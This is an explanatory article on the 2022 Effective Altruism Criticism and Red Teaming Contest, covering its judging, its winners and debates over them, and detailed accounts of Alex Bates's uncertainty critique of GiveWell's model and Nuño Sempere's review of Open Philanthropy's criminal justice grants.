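# The winning entries of the 2022 EA Criticism and Red Teaming Contest

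## What was the contest, who won, and how did the judges choose?

The EA Criticism and Red Teaming Contest was a competition for written criticism of effective altruism. It ran online, on the Effective Altruism Forum, from June to September 2022. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good they can. Their main causes are global health, animal welfare and preventing catastrophes that could end or cripple civilization. Red teaming means deliberately looking for faults in a plan, model or belief, in this case one that people in the movement hold.

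Entrants aimed much of their criticism at a few organizations. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the Forum and supports local effective altruism groups. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimates how much good programs do per dollar and directs donations accordingly. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is a large grantmaker close to the movement. Much of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

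### The call for entries

Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022) published the rules in *Announcing a contest* on June 1. They promised to award a full $100,000, in prizes of $20,000, $5,000 and $1,000. They also offered a separate $100,000 for any work likely to change the movement's course very significantly, which nobody won. The deadline was September 1, and entrants could submit only work published since March 25, when the organizers first mentioned the contest. CEA helped organize it. The prize money came from the regranting program of the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX.

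The organizers thought there was too little good criticism, especially among charities. Unlike a company, which eventually runs out of money if it serves nobody, a charity can keep raising funds whether or not its programs work. The organizers also worried that the movement would become deferential as it grew, and hoped to attract outside experts.

Judges were to ask how much an entry had changed their minds about something important, and a large shift in confidence counted as a change of mind. Vaintrob and colleagues also said they would look for entries that were critical, important, constructive, transparent, aware of existing replies, novel and focused, though none of these qualities was compulsory. An entrant could check a piece of work, find it sound and still win. The organizers cautioned against criticizing particular individuals or questioning their motives, especially without asking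 them first.

### The winners

The panel announced its decisions in October 2022 and went $20,000 over the planned budget.

| Prize | Winner and subject | Entries | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Alex Bates, on GiveWell's cost-effectiveness model and on uncertainty analysis | 2 | $25,000 |
| Top | Jennifer Lin, on a forecast of advanced AI | 1 | $20,000 |
| Top | Lukas Gloor, on population ethics | 1 | $20,000 |
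| Second | Seven essays at $5,000 each | 7 | $35,000 |
| Honorable mention | Twenty entries at $1,000 each | 20 | $20,000 |
| **Total** | | **31** | **$120,000** |

Bates, who entered as Froolow, received a combined first and second prize because his two essays covered similar ground. Three of the second prizes went to reviews of organizations. Nuño Sempere reviewed Open Philanthropy's criminal justice grants, and anonymous authors reviewed CEA and the charity reviewer Animal Charity Evaluators. Haydn Belfield won for a history of scientists who wrongly believed they were in an arms race, and Toby Crisford won for an argument against a statistical idea about past catastrophes. Tyler Alterman and Michael Nielsen wrote about the movement as a whole and how it affects the people in it.

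Seven of the honorable mentions were philosophical, two dealt with climate and energy, four with particular organizations, and seven with the movement's culture and practice. In one of the philosophical entries, David Thorstad modeled the value of the future and worked out what a person would have to believe to reach certain conclusions about existential risk. The panel thought the top comment on it answered him so well that the Forum team paid the commenter $1,000 from its own budget.

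The entry by Joel McGuire, Samuel Dupret and Michael Plant had perhaps the most measurable effect of the twenty. They replicated GiveWell's analysis of deworming programs and argued that it made too little allowance for benefits that fade over time. Alex Cohen replied for GiveWell that accounting for this decay would lower the estimated value of deworming, and that doing so earlier would have redirected between $2 million and $8 million in grants. Elizabeth Van Nostrand argued that a movement that encourages veganism was giving its members too little guidance on nutrition. The panel liked her specificity but doubted some of her facts. One mention went to an unpublished critique that Sempere sent privately to the organization concerned. The panel urged him to report within a year on how the organization had responded, or to publish the critique if the organization had not dealt with his core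 claims.

### How the panel judged

Vaintrob and colleagues named thirteen judges, including themselves, most of whom worked in or near the movement. Zachary Robinson was chief of staff at Open Philanthropy, Owen Cotton-Barratt sat on CEA's board, and three others worked for CEA. Nicole Ross, one of those three, later stepped down, and the organizers recruited Aaron Gertler and Bruce Tsai to help with the volume of entries. Tsai and another judge, Gavin Leech, together gave more than a quarter of all the scores.

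There were 341 submissions. The panel disqualified about 45, usually because they predated the March cutoff, and about 60 became finalists. The judges cast nearly 800 votes, with at least two for every submission and at least four for every top or second prize winner. Two votes per submission accounts for 682, leaving fewer than 120 extra votes, so at least roughly two thirds of the submissions received only two. Some of the honorable mentions also won with only two votes.

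When the judges lacked expertise in a subject, they tried to consult outside experts, one of whom assessed the essays by Bates. Judges with a conflict of interest recused themselves from several of the reviews of organizations. This mattered most for the review of CEA, since several judges had ties to it.

No judge could veto a winner, and an essay with a few strong advocates could win despite other judges' objections. The panel reasoned that seeking consensus favors uncontroversial essays. An essay that everyone mildly likes will beat one that half the readers find important and half find confused, and attacks on a movement's basic framework tend to divide readers this way. Such attacks are hard to evaluate, but they matter a great deal if they are right. Under this policy, a prize did not amount to endorsement. Not every judge read every winner, and the judges never settled some disagreements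 about who deserved a prize.

One panelist guessed that the more an essay attacked the foundations of effective altruism, the less it gave anyone to act on. Laying new foundations and deriving clear actions are both a lot of work, and few writers do both in one essay. If the guess is right, the rules' preference for constructive entries would work against the deepest ones.

### Did the rules screen out deeper criticism?

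Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger, entered the contest by criticizing it. In *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* (2022), he argued that the organizers wanted criticism of tactics, and mostly of strategy too, as long as the critic left the movement's basic assumptions alone. He listed 21 assumptions that he believed the movement takes for granted, including utilitarianism (roughly, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being), an emphasis on what people can measure, selflessness, and the treatment of anything outside the framework as worthless. He disagreed with 13 of them and thought the movement took another four too far.

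Mowshowitz's evidence was a close reading of the criteria. He asked why the contest scored anything else if its aim was to change minds. Most of the paragraph on being "critical" is reassurance that entrants need not disagree with their target. He objected most to the request for constructive proposals. He argued that errors survive in organizations because people keep quiet about a problem until they have a solution, and that a red team's job is to find where a plan will fail, not to repair it. He also noticed that the judges were all insiders. Insiders can tell whether an essay has changed an insider's mind, but entrants have reason to hold back criticism that insiders would find unwelcome. He conceded that the literal wording did not forbid deep criticism, and he did not think the organizers had discouraged it on purpose, but he thought the overall tone had that effect.

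A commenter on *Transcript of a Twitter Discussion on EA from June 2022*, which records the exchange that led to the essay, added that excellent criticism of the movement already existed. The commenter argued that people who write to the judges' timetable are more likely to share the movement's assumptions and fiddle with details.

The contest's written rules give Mowshowitz's complaint little support. Vaintrob and colleagues wrote that entrants could simply point out where something was going wrong, and they allowed broad criticism of the movement, though they thought focused critiques were more likely to be new. The panel's published reasons support him more. It called Nielsen's essay a very strong critique of the movement as a whole but faulted it for proposing no alternative, and it found Alterman's recommendations vague. Both still won $5,000, and Gloor won $20,000 for an essay the panel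 called very abstract, so a lack of practical proposals evidently counted against an essay but didn't rule out a prize. Mowshowitz also complained that the tone put people off writing at all, which a list of winners can't confirm or refute.

The panel gave Mowshowitz an honorable mention. The judges liked his list of 21 assumptions as a starting point for discussion but faulted him for making few recommendations that readers could act on. Many judges rejected his claims about criticism and parts of the list. Because the essay was about the judges, they all had a conflict of interest and the usual recusals were impossible, though at least one judge stepped aside anyway.

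The panel pointed readers to a different view from the blogger Scott Alexander, whose essay Zabel (2022) excerpted on the Forum in *Criticism of Criticism of Criticism*. Alexander compared a specific critique of Open Philanthropy's criminal justice program with a sweeping one about individualism and social structures. He could not have guessed the specific critique's conclusion before reading it, but he could guess the sweeping one's pretty well. In *Highlights From The Comments On Criticism Of Criticism Of Criticism*, he added that he had expected somebody to argue the reverse, that organizations welcome specific criticism to fend off the fundamental kind, and said that Mowshowitz had more or less done so. The two positions are compatible, since a familiar objection may teach its reader little and still be correct, and an organization can learn a lot from corrections to its spreadsheets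 while its premises go unexamined.

Some of the judges also had doubts. One, who described their outlook as left-leaning and non-consequentialist (not judging acts by their results alone), largely agreed with Mowshowitz. This judge wished the contest had drawn well-informed socialist and anarchist critiques in terms that effective altruists could appreciate. The judge also noted that the movement's most vocal online critics had stayed away, presumably because they would rather see it disappear than improve it. The same judge thought the panel had underrated an essay on demographics and power, which examined how GiveWell decides the relative worth of different benefits, and would have given it at least $5,000. Still, the judge had expected little from the contest and was pleasantly surprised.

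Another judge, who read 170 entries, found that most critics made the same points, some of them in circulation since 2011, and that nearly all the academic papers addressed a version of the movement several years out of date. This judge also partly defended the winners, arguing that a fundamental challenge rarely changes anyone's mind the day they read it and may take about three years, so a panel that rewards changed minds within weeks will overlook some of the best challenges. If so, that is also a reason not to judge entries by whether they immediately change the judges' minds.

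In April 2025, a Forum user called Yarrow gave a harsher count in a comment on *How Democratic Is Effective Altruism* (Vandaele, 2025). Going by the summaries of the 31 winners, Yarrow found only four that criticized effective altruism as such: those by Alterman and Nielsen, and honorable mentions by Abraham Rowe and by an author named Helen. These four won $12,000, a tenth of the prize money. Yarrow was looking for objections that a skeptical outsider would raise, or that might lead a member to think less of the movement or leave it. The organizers had defined their subject as the movement's ideas, institutions, projects and communities, and all 31 winners fit that definition. Four seems low even by Yarrow's standard, since Gloor's essay and several of the philosophical honorable mentions challenge premises on which much of the movement's reasoning depends. But most of the prize money went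 to people who wanted effective altruists to do the same things better.

### The essay on Sam Bankman-Fried's money

On August 31, 2022, the day before the deadline, a pseudonymous author unaffiliated with the movement entered *The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest*. Bankman-Fried had pledged his entire fortune to causes aligned with effective altruism. The author argued that this gave the movement a reason to protect his reputation, answer his critics and silence its own doubts, perhaps without anyone noticing. 80,000 Hours, a careers organization within the movement, had received money from him and covered him very favorably without presenting the donations as a conflict of interest. The author wanted the movement to disclose such conflicts and guard against them, and warned that a scandal around Bankman-Fried would inevitably damage it. The author also admitted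 to a personal conflict of interest, the temptation to go easy on a jury of effective altruists.

The essay did not win a prize, but after the results came out, one judge included it in a short list of other submissions worth reading. The judge was unsure about including it and did not accept every claim, but thought dependence on a few donors was an important risk.

FTX collapsed a few weeks later, in November. The staff of the fund that had financed the prizes resigned and told grantees in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) that they could no longer support their work. *Is Effective Altruism Now Defective?* (Van Zuylen-Wood, 2022), a report for *New York* magazine, described a movement bracing for the financial and reputational havoc that the essay had warned of.

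In a comment on *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, Mowshowitz called his own entry "largely a failed experiment" that had changed few minds. A reader replied that it had aged incredibly well. The reader wrote that the contest had done nothing to avert the disaster ahead, and that the top prizes had gone to incremental suggestions while the one person gesturing at the real problem was ignored.

The reply goes too far. A judge had publicly recommended the essay while FTX was still in business. The essay was about incentives, and its author held that whether they had yet distorted anyone's judgment was almost secondary. It did not predict fraud, as a reader who went looking for it after the collapse acknowledged. With 341 submissions, one or two were bound to look prescient after almost any disaster, and a $1,000 prize in October would hardly have affected the collapse in November.

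The case exposes a weakness in the contest's design, which had no procedure for a conflict of interest that all the judges shared. Recusal works when one judge has a tie that the others lack, but the donor the essay was about funded the whole competition. The organizers disclosed this funding from the start, and nothing suggests that it swayed a vote. But their advice against criticizing individuals can only have discouraged entrants from scrutinizing Bankman-Fried.

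## What did Bates find wrong with GiveWell's model, and was he right?

Alex Bates builds cost-effectiveness models for a large pharmaceutical company. In his field, health economics, companies use such models to argue that a drug is worth its price, and regulators look for flaws in them to get the price down. Bates, an outsider to effective altruism, heard of the contest through Scott Alexander's blog. He reviewed GiveWell's 2022 spreadsheet as critically as he would review one from his own profession.

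### Rebuilding the spreadsheet

The spreadsheet covered nine charities and expressed each result as a multiple of GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households. GiveWell generally looked for programs at least ten times as cost-effective as cash. Bates wanted to rearrange so much of the model that he rebuilt it from scratch. He left out New Incentives because he ran out of time. His results came within 35% of GiveWell's for every charity he modeled except the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which provides mosquito nets. He took the match as strong evidence that GiveWell's estimates were reliable, and said he would be pleased to send a regulator a model whose errors were no worse.

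Most of his first essay is about how the spreadsheet was built. Users had to enter data on about 12 sheets, compared with three in his version. Some sheets drew numbers from others, so an analyst who updated one charity could alter another without noticing. One row contained a special correction for Kenya that anyone would erase by copying the standard formula across the row. Bates also couldn't tell why GiveWell had relied on some studies and not others, because he saw no sign of the systematic literature searches that drug modelers do for important inputs.

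He thought all of this was easy to fix. The serious fault, in his view, was that GiveWell did no uncertainty analysis. It entered one best guess in each cell and calculated a single result, with no measure of how likely it was to be recommending the wrong charity. His second essay, *Methods for improving uncertainty analysis in EA cost-effectiveness models* (2022), explains the standard remedies. Bates did not claim they were original and said that an introductory health economics textbook would cover the same material.

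### From one input to all of them

The simplest remedy is scenario analysis, which means changing an input and seeing how the result changes. GiveWell guessed that the durable goods people buy with GiveDirectly's cash keep 20% of their value after ten years, but said it was extremely unsure. Bates tried 0% and 100%, the lowest and highest values possible, and GiveDirectly's estimated benefit changed by about 20%. He considers a change important if it would lead a donor to fund a different charity.

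Threshold analysis finds the value of an input at which a decision would change. Bates believed GiveWell had forgotten to count indirect deaths (deaths from other causes that malaria makes more likely) in its estimate for AMF. GiveWell put the number of indirect deaths at between 0.5 and 1 for each direct death. Bates calculated that AMF would overtake Sightsavers, the leading charity in his version of the model, only if that number exceeded 1.44, so an analyst who is confident that it is lower can stop researching it.

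Deterministic sensitivity analysis applies the same idea across the whole model. The analyst sets one input at a time to a low and a high value, keeps the others at their best guesses, and ranks the inputs by how much they change the result. Bates counted at least 124 inputs. He varied most of them by 5%, 20% or 50%, depending on how well established he thought each number was. In at least ten cases, the change made Helen Keller International (HKI), which provides vitamin A supplements, a better choice than Sightsavers, whose program treats parasitic worms.

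The inputs that mattered most were largely moral judgments, such as the discount rate, which sets how much less a benefit counts for each year it is delayed, and the value of a year of life relative to a higher income. Donors who agree on every fact can still disagree about these, so Bates concluded that there is probably no single best charity for every donor and that GiveWell was right to recommend several.

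But this result comes partly from the ranges he chose. He let the discount rate fall from 4% to zero, a bigger proportional change than the 50% he allowed for the most uncertain ordinary inputs. He also treated the formula that converts income into well-being as a philosophical matter in one place and as a factual question worth researching in another. Moral inputs may plausibly dominate, but his numbers don't establish that they do.

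Changing inputs one at a time misses what happens when several are wrong together. Probabilistic sensitivity analysis instead draws every input at random from its range, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. Bates did 500 runs. Sightsavers was the most cost-effective charity in about a third of them and HKI in another third, while AMF and two other deworming charities shared most of the rest.

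Bates warned that a charity with a one-in-three chance of being best shouldn't necessarily get a third of the money, because it might do badly in the other runs. Malaria Consortium, which gives children preventive malaria drugs, came first in only about 5% of runs despite a good average. It does best when malaria is worse than expected, but AMF also does well then and was slightly better in Bates's model. On average across the runs, AMF and HKI both beat Sightsavers, which had ranked first when the model used only best guesses. Bates suspected that his lopsided range for the discount rate caused this change.

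He then combined the two methods in an acceptability curve. He set one disputed input to a series of values, drew all the others at random, and plotted each charity's chance of being best. When the disputed input was the trade-off between health and income, the lines for Sightsavers and HKI crossed at 3.5. A donor choosing between the two therefore only needs to decide whether a year of one person's life is worth more than doubling the incomes of 3.5 people for a year. Donors who think it is would lean toward HKI, and the rest toward Sightsavers.

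Bates acknowledged that his ranges came from "my finger in the air", and he told readers to take every result about GiveWell with a huge grain of salt until GiveWell had supplied its own ranges. The 500 runs show what the method can produce, but the one-third figures shouldn't be read as real odds.

Bates also wanted to replace GiveWell's ten-times rule, which would reject a program that was certain to be 9.9 times as good as cash. His substitute made good outcomes count for less and bad ones for more. A commenter objected that this isn't how a cautious person decides, and Bates agreed, calling the substitute more of a proof of concept.

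### What is a study worth?

Value-of-information analysis estimates how much it is worth paying to resolve uncertainty. If a study might lead a funder to choose a better charity, the funder should pay at most the expected gain from the switch.

Bates's example was the discount GiveWell applied to HKI for possible waste, such as staff treating the same child twice or local partners inventing data. GiveWell counted each dollar given to HKI as 66 cents. Bates supposed that the true figure could be anything from 32 to 100 cents, all equally likely, and calculated that HKI would beat Sightsavers only above 92 cents. That is 8 cents of a 68-cent range, so the study would have about a 12% chance of changing which charity came out ahead.

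In 2018 GiveWell directed about $65 million. If all of it went to Sightsavers, it would buy about 7 million units of benefit, at $9.20 each. If HKI turned out to be in the top stretch, the same money would buy about 7.2 million units from HKI. Bates valued the extra 0.2 million units a year over 40 years, discounted at 4%, and multiplied the result by the 12% chance that the study would make a difference.

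| | 40 years of giving | One year of giving |
|---|---|---|
| Extra benefit if HKI is better | 0.2 million units a year | 0.2 million units |
| Value at $9.20 a unit | about $35 million | about $1.8 million |
| Multiplied by the 12% chance | **about $4 million** | **about $0.2 million** |

Nearly all of the study's estimated value comes from counting its benefits over 40 years. One year's $65 million buys the 7 million units once, so the larger figure assumes that GiveWell gives the same amount every year for four decades, that the study's finding stays true throughout, and that nobody would otherwise have discovered it. The study would be worth about $0.2 million if its finding guided only one year's grants, and about $1 million if it guided five years' grants.

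Bates warned that he had simplified drastically and that this nearly always raised the value. When he used more realistic distributions, the HKI question dropped off his list of priorities. He also divided the values by ten because GiveWell spreads its money across many programs. The remaining list included $1 million to learn how the causes of child deaths have changed where HKI works and $500,000 to repeat the main deworming trial.

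### The panel's verdict and GiveWell's reply

The panel admired Bates for rebuilding the whole model to find out which faults mattered. The outside expert it consulted called the work a gift to GiveWell, since replicating a complex model is tedious and often thankless. The judges weren't sure that any of GiveWell's recommendations should change, so some judges thought Bates exaggerated when he rated the missing uncertainty analysis "extremely severe". The panel also wondered how far the lessons applied outside fields that rely on measurement.

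The first doubt is strong by Bates's own standard, which is that a fault matters if fixing it would change what a donor does. He showed that a donor's choice could change, but only by using ranges he had guessed. On the second doubt, Bates later applied the same approach to forecasts of AI risk, and Open Philanthropy gave him a prize for it in its 2023 AI Worldviews Contest, although the judges did not endorse everything in the winning essays.

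In 2023 GiveWell published an item-by-item reply and rejected most of the alleged errors. Bates had complained that GiveWell divided GiveDirectly's cash among 4.7 household members but simply doubled the income gains from deworming. GiveWell answered that a lump sum benefits the whole household equally, while a raise for one earner matters less in a household that has several. Bates had also asked why GiveWell adjusted for harm to neighbors when valuing GiveDirectly's transfers but not when valuing New Incentives'. GiveWell replied that New Incentives pays about $11 and GiveDirectly roughly $1,000, so any harm to neighbors from New Incentives' payments would probably be minimal.

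GiveWell did accept the logic of one correction. It had added the risk that a charity loses money to the risk that its monitoring data are false, which counts some losses twice. It estimated that fixing this would change results by around 5%, too little to affect most grants.

GiveWell also rejected Bates's claim about indirect malaria deaths. For Malaria Consortium, it had started from the drugs' effect on malaria and then added deaths from other causes. For AMF, it had started from trials that measured how nets affect deaths from every cause, so the total already included the indirect deaths. Bates accepted this. His correction had counted some lives twice, as he had suspected when he made it, and it was the main reason his result for AMF differed so much from GiveWell's.

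The threshold method is useful even though GiveWell had not made the omission that Bates used it to test. Bates found that the supposed omission would not change the top choice, so GiveWell could tell that the dispute could not affect the ranking in Bates's model.

Bates conceded that "errors" had been too harsh a word for most of his list, but he stood by the household example. About 40% of the benefit from GiveDirectly's cash comes from investments that pay out over ten years, and he saw no reason to share that income out differently from wages. He made a mistake about indirect deaths in the AMF calculation, but the calculation's layout was a real problem. GiveWell acknowledged in December 2022 that it was poorly structured and confusing, and that other critics had understandably made the same mistake.

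### The optimizer's curse

GiveWell made that acknowledgment while announcing the results of its own competition, the Change Our Mind Contest, which offered prizes for criticism of its cost-effectiveness models and received 49 entries. Bates's first essay won an honorable mention worth $5,000, as did an entry by Sam Nolan, Hannah Rokebrand and Tanae Rao that replaced the single numbers in GiveWell's models with probability distributions. Nolan had already done this for GiveWell's analysis of GiveDirectly, using Squiggle, a programming language for uncertain estimates. *What I learned from the criticism contest*, a personal look back at the Forum's competition, lists Nolan with Bates and Jennifer Lin among the obvious favorites.

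Noah Haber, who won one of the two $20,000 first prizes, gave a stronger reason than Bates had for taking uncertainty seriously. A funder who picks the programs with the highest estimates will tend to pick those whose estimates are too high, and the noisiest estimates are the most likely to be far too high. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. Suppose program A is known to be worth 10, while program B is worth 8 but its estimate is equally likely to be 3 or 13. A funder who always picks the higher estimate will choose B half the time, expecting 13 and getting 8, when A would have given 10. This wastes money even if the funder doesn't mind risk.

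Haber proposed that GiveWell simulate each program's range of results and rank programs by a low point in that range, such as the 20th percentile. GiveWell declined in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (December 2023), arguing that it already corrects for the curse by marking down doubtful inputs before they enter the model. For example, it cuts the measured effect of deworming on adult income by 87% because nobody has replicated the study and the effect looks implausibly large. Ranking by the 20th percentile would penalize deworming a second time for the same doubt. GiveWell also thinks its staff can judge the plausibility of a single input more easily than that of a final score.

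This is a good answer as long as GiveWell marks inputs down consistently, and GiveWell found cases where it had not. It had averaged very noisy tests of mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide separately for each country, so it reduced the estimated effect of nets by 59% in Chad and by 14% in neighboring Nigeria, a difference it no longer believed. It also admitted that it can't prove its approach is better than Haber's, because nobody observes the true values.

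Rao tried a version of the correction in *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification*, pulling each charity's score toward a common expectation and adjusting the noisiest scores most. This moved New Incentives from second to fourth among GiveWell's top charities. Rao called the calculation rough and no longer endorses every argument in the piece. If GiveWell is already as skeptical in choosing its inputs as it believes, the calculation also applies some of that skepticism twice.

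GiveWell also objected that a simulation covers only the uncertainty in a model's inputs and can't account for benefits or harms that the model leaves out. This objection applies to Bates as well. For example, GiveDirectly's results formed a tight cluster in his simulation, and he wrote that there was good certainty about both its costs and its benefits. After new research, GiveWell now estimates that GiveDirectly's main program is three to four times as cost-effective as it had thought, which is well outside that cluster.

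### What GiveWell does now

GiveWell adopted part of what Bates and the others asked for. In the December 2023 document, which thanks him by name, it promised to publish the 25th and 75th percentiles for its most important inputs and to run simple simulations for its top charities to get a range for the final result. In one example, GiveWell gave a net campaign in Uganda a best guess of 18 times the value of cash, with a range of 7 to 27. It would still rank programs by best guess, so it didn't expect its grants to change much. It wanted the ranges to catch mistakes, direct its research and remind everyone how rough the numbers are.

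GiveWell quickly kept the first half of the promise. *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024), its report on preventive malaria drugs, gives a range for each major input, based on the staff's own sense of how unsure they are, but gives only a single figure, 18, for the overall result. When a Forum user later asked where the full ranges were, Alex Cohen of GiveWell replied that it had not added them yet but should. He said that the simulations had run into problems and that GiveWell had chosen to publish its updated reports without them.

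GiveWell still left out the overall range on a grant page it published in July 2026, for a net campaign in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The page estimates the campaign at 16 times GiveWell's benchmark, which is roughly the old value of cash. It also shows how the result changes when each important input is set to the low or high end of its range. The death rate from malaria matters most, and on its own moves the result from 6 to 25. As of May 2026, 6 was the minimum GiveWell required for funding. So on GiveWell's own range, there is about a one-in-four chance that the death rate alone is low enough to bring the campaign down to the minimum or below. The page doesn't show how likely that is when the other inputs vary too, which is the question Bates's 500 runs were meant to answer.

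GiveWell now uses its models in some of the ways Bates recommended. For another net grant in the same country in 2026, GiveWell concentrated its research on three central inputs: how well nets prevent malaria, how many children catch it and die, and how long the nets last. It also pays for studies. According to GiveWell's *March 2026 Updates*, it made 18 grants in 2025, worth about $39 million in total, mainly to improve later funding decisions. One paid for a large trial of door-to-door delivery of a diarrhea treatment in Nigeria, and another for a survey of how much iron-fortified flour people eat in six Indian cities.

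Bates can't be credited with these grants, because GiveWell doesn't attribute them to him and was paying for information before he wrote. It had helped fund a larger survey in the long-running Kenyan study behind its deworming estimates, after forecasting how the results might change its views.

### The critique that moved an estimate

The deworming critique that won an honorable mention concerned the same Kenyan study. It came from McGuire, Dupret and Plant (2022) of the Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by how much happier they make people. They noticed that GiveWell assumed deworming a child raises income by the same proportion for 40 years of adult life. The follow-up surveys, roughly 10, 15 and 20 years after treatment, suggested that the gain shrinks by about 12% a year, which would leave little more than a quarter of it after a decade. The researchers calculated that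 allowing for this decline would cut the benefit by 60% or more and push most of the deworming charities below GiveWell's ten-times bar.

GiveWell's spreadsheet had no input for decay, so an analyst could have varied every number in it without finding the problem. Bates distinguished between varying a model's inputs and testing its structure, and praised the entry as a great example of testing structure.

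GiveWell agreed that it had given decay too little weight but thought the effect was much smaller than the critics claimed, for three reasons. The critics had started the decline from the average of the three surveys, but a shrinking benefit must start above its average. The three measurements were also imprecise enough that the decline might be due to chance. The third reason concerned the 87% markdown, which GiveWell might soften if it accepted the decay. McGuire and colleagues had found this suspicious, as though GiveWell were protecting a result it liked.

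Cohen defended the practice with an example in which an analyst expects an effect of about 0.5 and a noisier study reports 10. Weighting the two by their precision gives an estimate of about 1.1. If the study had reported 5, the estimate would be about 0.8. Halving the study's result lowers the estimate by only about 28%, because the analyst gives the noisier study little weight. The reasoning is sound, but it makes the final number depend heavily on what GiveWell expected beforehand, and GiveWell conceded that it had not explained such judgments well enough on its website.

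GiveWell put the likely reduction at 10 to 30%. An earlier correction would have redirected at most about 15% of the $55 million it had recommended for deworming since late 2019. In February 2023 the critics added a note to their essay that accepted a higher starting point as reasonable and replaced their 60 to 70% with GiveWell's range. GiveWell gave the institute $20,000 and said the critique had helped inspire the Change Our Mind Contest.

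## What did the reviews of Open Philanthropy and two other organizations conclude?

In June 2022, Nuño Sempere's *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy’s Bet On Criminal Justice Reform* argued that Open Philanthropy's criminal justice grants had probably done less good than the same money would have done in global health. Sempere also argued that Open Philanthropy could have noticed this sooner, and he speculated about why it hadn't. He built his own model of the grants because critics had only a few rough estimates to work from, whereas GiveWell publishes a full model of its charities that critics like Bates can examine.

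### A bet on one person

From 2013 to 2021, Open Philanthropy gave about $200 million to criminal justice reform in the United States. The country locks up around two million people, a far larger share of its population than most others do. Open Philanthropy aimed to reduce incarceration massively while keeping the public at least as safe, according to *Program Officer, Criminal Justice Reform*, its advertisement for someone to lead the work.

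The timing also looked good. A commenter on Sempere's essay recalled that in 2014 Republicans and Democrats seemed close to a compromise, partly because the Koch network of conservative charities had taken up the cause, so a little more effort might have won a large reform. Congress eventually passed only a limited bill, in late 2018, but states and cities did more.

In 2015 Open Philanthropy hired Chloe Cockburn, who had worked on the American Civil Liberties Union's campaign against mass incarceration. Karnofsky (2015) explained in *The Process of Hiring our First Cause-Specific Program Officer* that Open Philanthropy would largely defer to her, so any grant in the field would be at least partly "a bet on Chloe".

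The bet formally ended in 2021, when Open Philanthropy turned the program into an independent organization, Just Impact, under Cockburn. Open Philanthropy provided about $50 million to cover three and a half years. Its *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization* attributes the change mainly to GiveWell's top charities doing more good per dollar. The announcement also credits Cockburn's team with attracting other major donors and contributing to some notable wins. According to *Chloe Cockburn*, a short profile from the National Center for Family Philanthropy, Just Impact gives donors free advice and runs its own fund.

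### The price of a QALY

Many of the largest grants aimed to change the whole system, and Sempere found them too hard to estimate one by one. He instead modeled a single campaign costing 10 to 100 times what Open Philanthropy had spent. He measured the benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year of life in full health. The ranges below are his, and the averages follow from the skewed distributions that his software, Squiggle, assumes.

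| Input | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|
| People in prison or jail | 1.5 to 2.5 million | 2.0 million |
| Reduction if the campaign succeeds | 25% to 75% | 46% |
| QALYs lost per year in prison | 0.2 to 6 | 1.9 |
| Years by which the campaign speeds up reform | 5 to 50 | 20 |
| Chance of success | 1% to 10% | 4% |
| Share of the credit due to the funder | 50% to 100% | 72% |
| Cost | $2 to $20 billion | $8.1 billion |

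Multiplying the first six averages, before rounding, gives about 990,000 QALYs. Dividing the cost by that number gives $8,160 per QALY.

Sempere's original figure was $76,000 per QALY. He had calculated the cost per QALY for each simulated outcome and then averaged the results, which gives too much weight to outcomes in which reform achieves almost nothing. For example, if a $100 grant is equally likely to buy 1 QALY or 100, the cost per QALY is either $100 or $1, which averages to about $50. But a funder who makes many such grants will pay only about $2 per QALY. Commenters caught the mistake, and Sempere added corrected figures to the essay.

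He made similar estimates for three other uses of the money. For AMF's mosquito nets, he assumed a cost of $3,000 to $10,000 per life saved. For GiveDirectly, he used a colleague's estimate that doubling one person's consumption for a year costs $120 to $960. He also modeled a $5 to $15 million campaign to close Rikers Island, a large and notoriously bad New York jail.

| Use of the money | Average cost per QALY | 90% range |
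|---|---|---|
| AMF | $245 | $90 to $800 |
| GiveDirectly | $690 | $160 to $2,700 |
| Closing Rikers | $837 | $200 to $19,000 |
| Systemic reform | $8,160 | $1,300 to $290,000 |

On these numbers, systemic reform costs about 12 times as much per QALY as cash and 33 times as much as mosquito nets.

The harm of prison is the most uncertain input, since the top of its range is 30 times the bottom, but it isn't the reason reform looks expensive. Assuming a loss of 1.9 QALYs is generous to reform, because it makes a year in prison worse than being dead for that year. Open Philanthropy had estimated the loss at about half a QALY.

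Reform is expensive because it would cost billions of dollars and have a 4% chance of success. Sempere's averages imply that sparing one person a year in prison costs about $15,000. Open Philanthropy valued preventing a year in prison at $50,000 and a year in jail at $100,000, and it wanted benefits worth at least 100 times the cost. Its rule therefore allowed spending at most $500 per year of prison prevented and $1,000 per year of jail.

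### Did the grants do less good than the alternatives?

Nobody in the debate had firm evidence for the cost of reform or its odds of success. One commenter, a volunteer in criminal justice reform who had received Open Philanthropy funding, suggested a cost of $500 million to $5 billion and a 5% to 50% chance of success. These estimates would cut the cost per QALY by a factor of 20, to about $410, which is better than cash but still worse than nets. The commenter pointed out that the US incarceration rate had fallen by 20% between 2008 and 2019. Sempere replied that a funder can't take credit for a decline that would have happened anyway.

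Another commenter worked for Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities. The organization typically estimated that a policy campaign by a new charity would cost $1 million to $1.5 million and have a 10% to 50% chance of success. Sempere answered that such campaigns pick unusually promising targets, such as tobacco taxes in Mongolia, whereas American criminal justice is politically charged and many voters like harsh sentences. His answer explains much of the difference in cost, but it doesn't show that $2 to $20 billion is the right price.

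Sempere was encouraged that his ranges for nets and systemic reform didn't overlap, since this seemed to settle which was better despite the uncertainty. But the ranges would overlap with the first commenter's inputs. The gap depends on Sempere's guesses about cost and success, so it gives no reassurance to a reader who doesn't share them. Gooen, who commented on drafts of the essay, wouldn't have been surprised if other smart people had produced fairly different numbers.

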